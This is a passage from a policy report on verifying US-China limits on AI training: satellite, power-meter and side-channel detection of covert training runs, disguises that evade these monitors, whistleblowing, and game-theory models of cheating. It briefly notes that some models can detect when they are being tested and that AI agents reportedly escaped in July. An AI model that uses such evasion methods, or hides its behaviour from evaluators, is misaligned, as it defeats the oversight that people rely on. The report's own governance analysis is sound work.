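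Chips could help to prove their location. A trusted server would send a coded question that only one particular chip could answer, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, thinks this would work well if manufacturers built it into enough chips, because a large group that suddenly stopped replying would attract attention. But Scher and colleagues point out that owners of existing chips could refuse to update the software, which is one reason their draft treaty gives inspectors physical access.

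A full register would also show each government where its rival's most valuable computers are, which would help it plan sabotage or air strikes.

### Finding undeclared data centres

At 40 per cent of its peak speed, one H100 would take about 79 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. To break MIRI's limit in secret, a developer therefore needs 79 H100-years of computing, and can get it from many chips quickly or from fewer chips slowly:

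| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9 to 10 months | One 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. A building of that capacity needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. Below that capacity, detection quickly becomes harder. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. This is a single study based on public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

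Electricity records are of limited use for finding undeclared data centers. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a bitcoin mine. According to Scher, an H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so the load from 100 of them resembles that of 100 homes. Inspectors would also need records from local utilities, which a cheating government would be unlikely to hand over. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

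A developer can therefore break MIRI's limit within a month using 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the number that satellites can reliably detect. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to check, because the same chips would need about eight years to reach it. If governments lower the ceiling as training methods improve, they will have to find even smaller sites.

Dispersed chips are the hardest case to check. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and a single group of 16 would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. But a developer can connect several groups in different places. Rahman, who works at MIRI, calculates that such a network could pass the limit within two years, with hardware that costs less than $2 million. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the limit.

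The two years come from a formula. If a training run takes too long, somebody who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The longest run worth starting is

T = 1 / (growth of hardware + growth of methods + growth of spending),

where each term is a continuous yearly rate. At current rates the sum is about 2.7, so T is four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow all three, so that the sum falls to about 0.5 and T rises to two years. The better a treaty works at slowing AI, the more patient a cheat can afford to be, though a longer run also gives investigators and disgruntled employees more time to expose it.

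The cost of this kind of cheating rises steeply with the limit, from under $2 million at 10^24 FLOP to $31 million at 10^25 and $3.8 billion at 10^26. Rahman doubts that governments could stop it by watching internet traffic. The better remedies are inspections, rewards for informants, and a register that also counts the chips' memory.

### Monitoring declared chips

At a declared site, the chips may legally run existing models for customers but may not train a large new one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a system that can distinguish training from running. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, ran them or did unrelated work. A program that learned from the recordings identified the type of work with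 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the computer repeatedly pauses to adjust the model's parameters, which doesn't happen when people only use a model.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. They tested the program on each disguise after showing it only the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

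The monitor in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, is trained only on recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to guess how somebody might cheat. In a test on one H200 GPU, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator who corrupts the training recordings can make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

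Both experiments took real measurements, but on one chip. The New Carlisle data centre has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, so one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 80,000 an hour there. Inspectors could perhaps ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but neither experiment tested this.

A simpler option is a single meter on the whole building's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, inspectors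 would still catch at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, and the developer would need roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model. These figures come from simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Measuring the amount of computation is harder than recognising training. One operation can use more or less electricity depending on how the chip performs it, so the same meter reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work could go undetected by a power meter. In the worst case, it is 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in its declared mode of operation. Extra checks, such as repeating the declared work under observation, reduce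 this to 0.059 times.

Even 0.059 is too much at a large site under a low limit. At full speed, New Carlisle could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a day, and

0.059 × 6 × 10^25 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the figure for A100s also applied there, every day the meter could miss a run more than three times as large as MIRI allows. Inspectors at such a site could not add up the FLOP precisely enough, so they would have to establish that no large training was happening at all.

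They could also check what enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a gateway that would record a hash of all traffic. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data. The company would keep the data itself. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random and require the company to submit the matching data to a secure computer, which would check it without showing it to them. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k checks find at least one is

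1 − (1 − p)^k.

When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks find a false one with a probability of 96 per cent.

Nobody had built the gateway when its designers described it in June 2026, but they thought a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would not prevent a secret training run, but it would keep a company from sending the results out through its cables. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out by hand.

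Chips with built-in security features could give the most precise evidence, because they could log exactly what they ran. But their owners have the motive and opportunity to tamper with them, and a government may not trust chips from its rival's suppliers. Baker and colleagues think companies might have to replace insecure chips altogether. A more ambitious idea is to let a training run start only when several governments have approved it with cryptographic keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype of such a system exists.

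All of these techniques could leak secrets. Researchers have already used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design, so a rival's inspectors could use their probes to spy. The Oxford report suggests a data centre that both sides have examined and trust, where software would check a company's records and release only the result. Baker and colleagues list building such a facility among the remaining tasks.

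### Inspections and whistleblowers

Suspicious buildings have to be inspected from the inside. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever made such a demand. MIRI's draft is weaker on this point because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

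The host country's fear of exposing secrets would be a serious obstacle to inspections. A Chinese team looking for chips at an American military laboratory would see whatever else was there. Inspectors also need other methods to find out where to go, and the owner of a hundred chips in a container could move them before the inspectors arrived.

Whistleblowers can help detect almost any violation, and governments already know how to run whistleblower programmes. America's financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards and anonymous channels for people who report secret AI projects, with asylum for them and their families. Baker and colleagues would limit what informants may disclose, to protect trade secrets.

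How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the project. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a government can make reporting less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their relatives. As AI takes over more of the work, a secret project will also need fewer people.

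Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps using lie-detector tests, which the CIA and the NSA require for their own staff. Scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening, so a suspicious result would justify little more than further investigation.

### Restrictions on research

MIRI's draft also bans research that would make the training limit less effective, and compliance with this ban is much harder to check. Coming up with a new training idea takes no chips, and testing it often takes very few. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, for about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can do that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

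Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one, so researchers who want to push the frontier need more chips to test them, and larger experiments are easier to notice. There are also fairly few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, and guesses that a ban with credible penalties, which could include prison, would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level.

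Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. One of the most useful is to review the code of every training run on monitored chips. If a secret team invented a better method, it could not use the method in any large declared data centre without revealing it. Software could do the review and report only violations, so inspectors wouldn't have to read a company's code. The inspectors would still need proof that the software had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

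Inspectors could also test models for improvements that the permitted methods don't explain. An unexplained improvement would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation, because researchers can't predict capability precisely and some models can detect when they are being tested. Better training data can be as hard to spot as better methods.

Secret projects will be harder to detect once AI systems can do most AI research, because such projects will need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any human experts whom an intelligence agency could watch or recruit. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge for this reason. Governments could also misuse the tools for monitoring researchers, for example to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

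### The claim that AI limits can't be verified

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* shortly before the May summit. The paper supports talks but opposes any binding agreement. It argues that a research programme that complies with an AI treaty is "indistinguishable" from one that violates it, and that AI has no measure equivalent to the tonnage once used to limit battleships.

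For the largest training runs, computing power is a fairly good equivalent of the tonnage limited by naval treaties, because a big run needs thousands of expensive chips from a handful of factories. A run the size of Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost five months and use about 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of that size would be difficult to hide. FLOP measure a model's capability only approximately, as tonnage did a battleship's fighting power.

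R Street is nearly right about research, because a team using eight chips to search for new drugs looks the same from outside as a team using them to test a forbidden training method. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is an intermediate case. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching a violation at a large declared data centre, but a much poorer one if the developer used 1,000 H100s in an ordinary building.

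*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic than R Street. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. They could verify some with existing hardware, but others would need major investment first. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could eventually be confident in each other's compliance, but warn that a determined state could probably get round the chip-based methods until engineers have made substantial progress. The power-monitoring experiments of autumn 2026 are a first step towards that progress.

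Until better tools are ready, governments could have owners switch off any declared data centre whose activity inspectors can't establish. Anyone with access to the site could then confirm that it has no power. This crude method would be reliable but extremely expensive, because the same chips also run the models that people are still allowed to use.

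## Why guardrails are easier to agree than training limits

Testing models for dangerous abilities protects a country whatever its rivals do. Limiting the size of its models protects it much less if rivals keep building larger ones, and may leave it behind. Two small games with invented numbers show this difference precisely. In each, the United States and China choose separately, and a higher number is better for the country that gets it.

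### A practice worth adopting alone

Suppose that testing models for help with biological weapons costs a country 1, in staff time and delayed releases, and brings it 3 in disasters avoided. The net gain is 3 − 1 = 2, and the rival's choice doesn't affect it:

| | China tests | China doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **US tests** | US 2, China 2 | US 2, China 0 |
| **US doesn't test** | US 0, China 2 | US 0, China 0 |

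Each country does better by testing its AI models, so both will test without a treaty, inspections or trust. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons fits this pattern, because both presidents already opposed letting AI decide whether to launch them.

An agreement can still help by lowering the cost of the practice. If an exchange of methods cut that cost from 1 to 0.5, each country's gain would rise to 2.5. Some sharing may benefit a country even if the other shares nothing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, since Chinese developers could build the methods into the open models they release.

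In practice, the benefit of a country's guardrails depends partly on its rival. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would focus the talks on misuse that "neither government can contain alone", and testing American models does not stop a criminal from downloading an untested Chinese one. But a country will still test as long as the protection it gets from its own tests outweighs the burden of running them.

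The incident channel is a mixed case. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, calls a channel for accidents in military command systems "self-enforcing" because both countries are vulnerable. This is plausible for an accident that Beijing might mistake for an attack, since Washington would protect itself by explaining what happened. It is less plausible for a small intrusion that nobody in China has noticed, because a warning would embarrass the United States and gain it almost nothing.

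Experienced negotiators expect even cooperation that requires little of either side to be difficult. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate twelve possible topics for US-China talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, are too few to settle much, but the former officials' doubts are worth taking seriously because they had negotiated with China.

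### A limit worth breaking

A training limit has different payoffs from guardrails. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent reasoned in much the same way on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress.

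The result can change if the countries face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each restrains itself until it discovers that the other has cheated, and from then on both race. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. If d is 0.8, a gain of 1 is worth 0.8 if it comes one period later and 0.64 two periods later. A government has a low d if it is impatient or expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway.

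A country that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period. Over time this is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

A country whose cheating stays hidden for k periods gets 4 in each of them and 1 in every later period:

4 × (1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + d^k / (1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4 × (1 − d^k) + d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in each hidden period. The bottom is how far its payoff falls after exposure.

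With d = 0.8, four hidden periods meet the condition (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41) and five just miss it (0.8^5 ≈ 0.328). Honesty is worth 15 in total, cheating for four periods about 13.9 and cheating for five about 15.1. Inspectors must therefore catch a cheat within four periods. How long they have depends heavily on d:

| Weight on the next period (d) | Longest that cheating can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | No time at all |
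| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.6 | 2 periods |
| 0.8 | 4 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 periods |

If a period is three months and d is 0.8, inspectors have a year. That may not be enough to find a secret site with 1,000 H100s, because satellites can't reliably detect a site that small. Fast progress in AI makes the problem worse, because a government that expects the race to be over in two years will care little about what happens afterwards.

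In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using algebra. She argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She proposes relying on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

### When the rival can never catch up

The calculation assumes that an exposed cheat falls back to 1, the payoff of an ordinary race. Suppose it keeps some of its lead and gets w instead. The condition becomes

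d^k ≥ 1 / (4 − w).

If w is 2, the right-hand side is 1/2, and inspectors have three periods to catch a cheat instead of four. If w is 3, the right-hand side is 1, and since d is less than 1, even one hidden period violates the condition. A cheat that gets more than 3 after exposure is better off than if it had kept the agreement, so the threat to resume racing no longer deters it.

AI could produce such a lead if it took over AI research. A secret model would help build a better successor, which would help build the next, and the country that had kept the agreement would fall further behind each time. Today's leads are short-lived, since open models catch up with the best closed ones within four to ten months. But a government's decision to sign depends on what it believes about future leads. Trump has repeatedly declared that the country that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A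 global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A president who means this literally has little reason to accept a limit on training if he might learn of a violation only after his country has lost.

Fear of superintelligence can also make restraint easier. Suppose that any racing carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each country 20. The expected loss is 2, so every outcome in which somebody races becomes worse by 2:

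| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US −2, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China −2 | US −1, China −1 |

Racing alone is now worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither country gains by cheating if the other keeps its word. Each would still race if it expected the other to, because racing together is worth −1 and restraint alone is worth −2. Both governments would then want the limit, and inspections would serve mainly to reassure each that the other was complying.

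MIRI and its critics disagree mainly about whether anyone could control superintelligence. If nobody can, as MIRI expects, a secret lead is worth nothing. A government that expects to stay in control still expects to gain by cheating. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing may be closer to MIRI's view than it seems, because nationwide chaos caused by a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably worries most about a rushed American model.

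### Who would give up more

The analysis so far has assumed that both countries have the same payoffs, but the United States is ahead, by about eight months according to McGuire in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. MIRI's draft would let companies keep using their existing models, so a limit that began today could make the American lead permanent. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it in second place for good. To get a mutual deal, they want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade. Letting China catch up first would also make a limit attractive to Beijing, but the United States would then lose its lead, which is what Trump most wants to keep.

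Inspections have a cost too, because they can expose secrets. If this costs each country 1 per period, an honest member gets 2 and a hidden cheat gets 3. More intrusive inspections are therefore worthwhile only if they also catch cheats sooner. These changes shorten the time that inspectors have:

| Change to the game | d^k must be at least | Longest hidden time if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3 | 4 periods |
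| Inspections cost each side 1 | (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2 | 3 periods |
| Mutual restraint is worth only 2 to the country behind | (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 2/3 | 1 period |

American law also makes binding limits harder to agree. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. A president can make a political commitment without the Senate's approval. When Semafor asked senators about AI talks with China, the Republican James Lankford supported the administration's approach, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal was more cautious. Supporting talks is a much smaller step than voting for a treaty that would stop American companies from training new frontier models. Congress could instead approve a limit by ordinary majorities in both houses, but that would still be far harder than issuing a joint statement.

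### Chinese suspicion of containment

A training limit can look to Beijing like another way to keep China behind. Many people in China believe that American talk of security hides "a strategic intent to contain China's development", according to China-US Focus. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave them more evidence by publishing an essay that called for AI development to slow down for safety. The essay also urged the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chips, though Amodei added that global pacing would require China's cooperation. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports. That reaction was harsh, but a Chinese official could fairly ask why China should accept a common limit from a country that was also trying to slow it down.

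The suspicion goes back to earlier arms control. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he sees that behavior as the better guide to how China will approach AI.

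Guardrails attract some of the same suspicion. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar, cautioned in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. According to the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post before the September talks that the talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies.

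A shared approach to testing could meet both conditions fairly easily, because American developers already test their models and testing doesn't affect who is ahead. It would be much harder for a training limit to meet the first condition. CCTV's post at least set terms for talks instead of rejecting them, and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

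### Why governments keep agreements informal

Informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation, according to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991). A treaty makes a promise more believable because a state stakes its reputation on keeping it. Governments often choose informal agreements because they stake less of their reputation on them. They can also reach these agreements quickly and quietly, avoid ratification, and change or abandon them later. Informal agreements can cover major issues, as when one ended the Cuban missile crisis.

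Reputation would help enforce a training limit, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an exposed cheat loses an extra 0.5 in every later period because other countries stop believing its promises, so it gets 0.5 instead of 1. The condition becomes d^k ≥ 1/3.5, or about 0.29. When d is 0.8, a binding text would then give inspectors five periods instead of four, but it would give them no extra time if the cheat's lead were permanent and large enough.

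Legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds it puzzling that states choose non-binding forms or leave out monitoring, since international law has few other ways to make promises credible. One explanation is that punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. If China broke a treaty and the United States responded with sanctions, American companies would lose Chinese customers. A looser agreement deters fewer violations but reduces the damage each one does to relations between the countries.

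"Non-binding" describes only one way in which an agreement can be soft. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, consider three: how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige states, and how much authority they delegate to a third party. States often prefer softer arrangements, which are easier to reach and take away less of their sovereignty. The agreements and proposals on AI differ on all three counts:

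| | Precision | Obligation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear pledge, 2024** | Fairly high, on a narrow point | Political | None |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Low, with no definition of an incident | Political | None |
| **"Minimum guardrails", November 2026** | None | Political at most | None |
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | High, with limits in FLOP | Legal | Extensive, but subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

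Vague wording lets governments sign the same joint statement while interpreting it differently, so each can claim success. Kimmel points out that Washington and Beijing can both call for "secure and controllable" AI while one means protecting users and the other means protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves far less room for differing interpretations, so negotiators would have to settle most of their disagreements before signing, including what counts as training.

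### What the talks should aim for

Sheehan doubts that binding agreements "with real teeth" are possible now, and treats them as a bonus. The best argument for his parallel approach is that even leading AI scientists don't know how to keep more powerful systems safe. A treaty can't make companies use a safeguard that nobody has invented, so learning to build AI safely matters more for now than identical rules. Governments can also ease the pressure to race by showing each other their precautions in talks. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

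MacCarthy and Schonander go further and reject bargaining altogether. They don't want the talks to aim even for shared norms. This is sensible in the testing game, where China gains 2 from testing its own models. If Washington offered chips in return for tests, Beijing would have a reason to delay the tests until it received them, and both countries would be less safe in the meantime. But a rule against bargaining excludes every practice that is worthwhile only if the other side adopts it too. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave international regulation to separate talks.

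McGuire also wants narrow talks on safety, but he would combine them with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He thinks China would probably break any agreement it signed today and that nobody could verify one. He estimates that Chinese production this year amounts to only about 2 per cent of the AI computing power of American firms, and that much tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then want an agreement that put even modest constraints on American AI, and would be more likely to comply because it would expect superior American models to expose any cheating. He rejects waiting for a disaster to change minds in Beijing, because the disaster might be too terrible.

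The training game supports half of this argument: pressure could make China readier to sign, but it could also make the United States less likely to comply. If pressure lowers China's payoff from an open race from 1 to 0, the condition for China falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and inspectors have six periods to catch it cheating. But a larger lead also makes racing more attractive to the United States. If the American payoff rises from 1 to 2, inspectors have only three periods to catch American cheating.

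More pressure would also strengthen Chinese suspicions and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies were ordering few Nvidia H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, as they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were many years behind.

Advocates of a treaty reply to all three positions that easy agreements change little. Their best support comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who argued that states may comply with most treaties because the treaties require so little. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from this compliance that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without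 it. A deeper agreement creates a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

An agreement to test models for help with biological weapons could therefore have perfect compliance and no depth, because both countries would have tested anyway. Ten years of such compliance would not show whether they could keep to a training limit. Easy agreements may even make binding limits harder to reach. Kimmel notes that governments sometimes want talks that achieve nothing, because these make them look responsible or delay binding rules. Xiao thinks that child protection, jobs and education may be the easiest subjects for the two governments to discuss. These are worth discussing, but no agreement on them would slow the AI race.

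Pressure for a deeper agreement is growing inside the industry. The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The center considers an American proposal that companies "police themselves" insufficient after AI agents escaped in July. It didn't expect the September talks to produce a treaty, but it wanted them to begin work on pacing. The governments clearly delivered only one of the five results it asked for, the communication channel.

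States can comply with a shallow agreement without changing much, so compliance alone doesn't show progress. Shallow agreements can still be useful, since a better virus test can save lives and a timely warning can prevent a war.

### Restricting open weights as a test case

Being non-binding does not by itself explain why guardrails are easy to agree, because a non-binding promise to stop publishing dangerous open-weight models could still be hard to agree. Suppose that each country that stops gives both countries 2 units of benefit, because criminals everywhere lose a source of models. By stopping, the United States loses 1 unit and China loses 3, since Chinese companies rely on open models to win users abroad. China is then 1 unit worse off if it stops, whatever the United States does.

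| Who restricts open weights | Result for the US | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States | 1 | 2 |
| Only China | 2 | −1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

The United States does better by restricting its models whatever China does. China does better by continuing to publish its models, which gives it a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if the United States restricts, and 0 instead of −1 if it doesn't. Detecting cheating isn't the obstacle, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model. The United States could threaten to resume publishing its own models, but it would lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

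China would lose 1 by joining the United States in limiting training, and the United States would gain 2, so compensation worth between 1 and 2 would leave both better off. Chips are the obvious compensation, but MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan all want to keep them out of the talks. Their approach can deliver the guardrails that each country wants anyway, but not limits on training.

The real American cost may be higher than 1, since Bessent said in September that the United States needs more open-source models to counter China. MacCarthy's plan would partly avoid the problem by having American hosting services require safety certificates for foreign open models. This wouldn't need Beijing's consent, and China might later copy the system or rely on it. But developers could still publish uncertified models on websites elsewhere.

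Military AI follows the same pattern. Bessent's claim that competition won't affect the understanding on human involvement is believable for a nuclear launch, but much less so for a drone that has to react within a second, because waiting for a human could lose the battle. The legal form is the same in both cases, and they differ only in how much a country gives up by holding back.

Some binding commitments are also easy to agree because they require little of states. After Chernobyl, states accepted a duty to warn of nuclear accidents, which demanded much less of them than a ban on reactors would have. Legal form still matters, because a treaty needs the US Senate's approval and is harder to abandon. But removing the word "binding" from MIRI's draft would barely change the incentives to race.

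Even a binding training limit could be easy to agree if it were high enough. The largest training runs may now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a limit of 10^29 FLOP would not restrict any company today. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach the limit in a little under two years, and each government would then be tempted to cheat.

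## What past pledges and treaties show

AI companies made voluntary safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024, and enough time has passed for researchers to check whether the companies kept them. No state has limited AI training, so evidence on binding limits has to come from treaties on other things, such as warships, biological weapons, missiles and refrigerants. Some of those treaties followed looser agreements, so researchers can also study whether the looser agreements helped.

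### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

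Companies scored an average of 53 per cent for keeping their pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed a year later than most. On protecting model weights, the pledge that matters most for preventing model theft, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its pledge, so the company may still have kept it. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models, and a company might have good reasons to keep its defences secret. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither passed automatically.

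The six members of the industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the compliance is the shallow kind that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described in treaties. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the figures can't show how much the pledge changed their behaviour.

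### The Seoul commitments after two years

One of the Seoul promises, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is much easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count.

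Signatories faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and most of those that missed it remained without a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories without one in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. Z.ai and Mistral had none by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The existing frameworks commit companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

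This standard is demanding for a young industry, and it measures companies' written commitments rather than their actions. But the wording affects whether anyone can tell if a company has kept its promise. Most of the twelve used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

In the *AI Safety Index*, the most recent broad assessment, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute that publishes the index campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral complained that the method penalises open models.

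The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, a finding that depends much less on the reviewers' opinions. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These pledges were the closest that voluntary commitments came to limiting development.

### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

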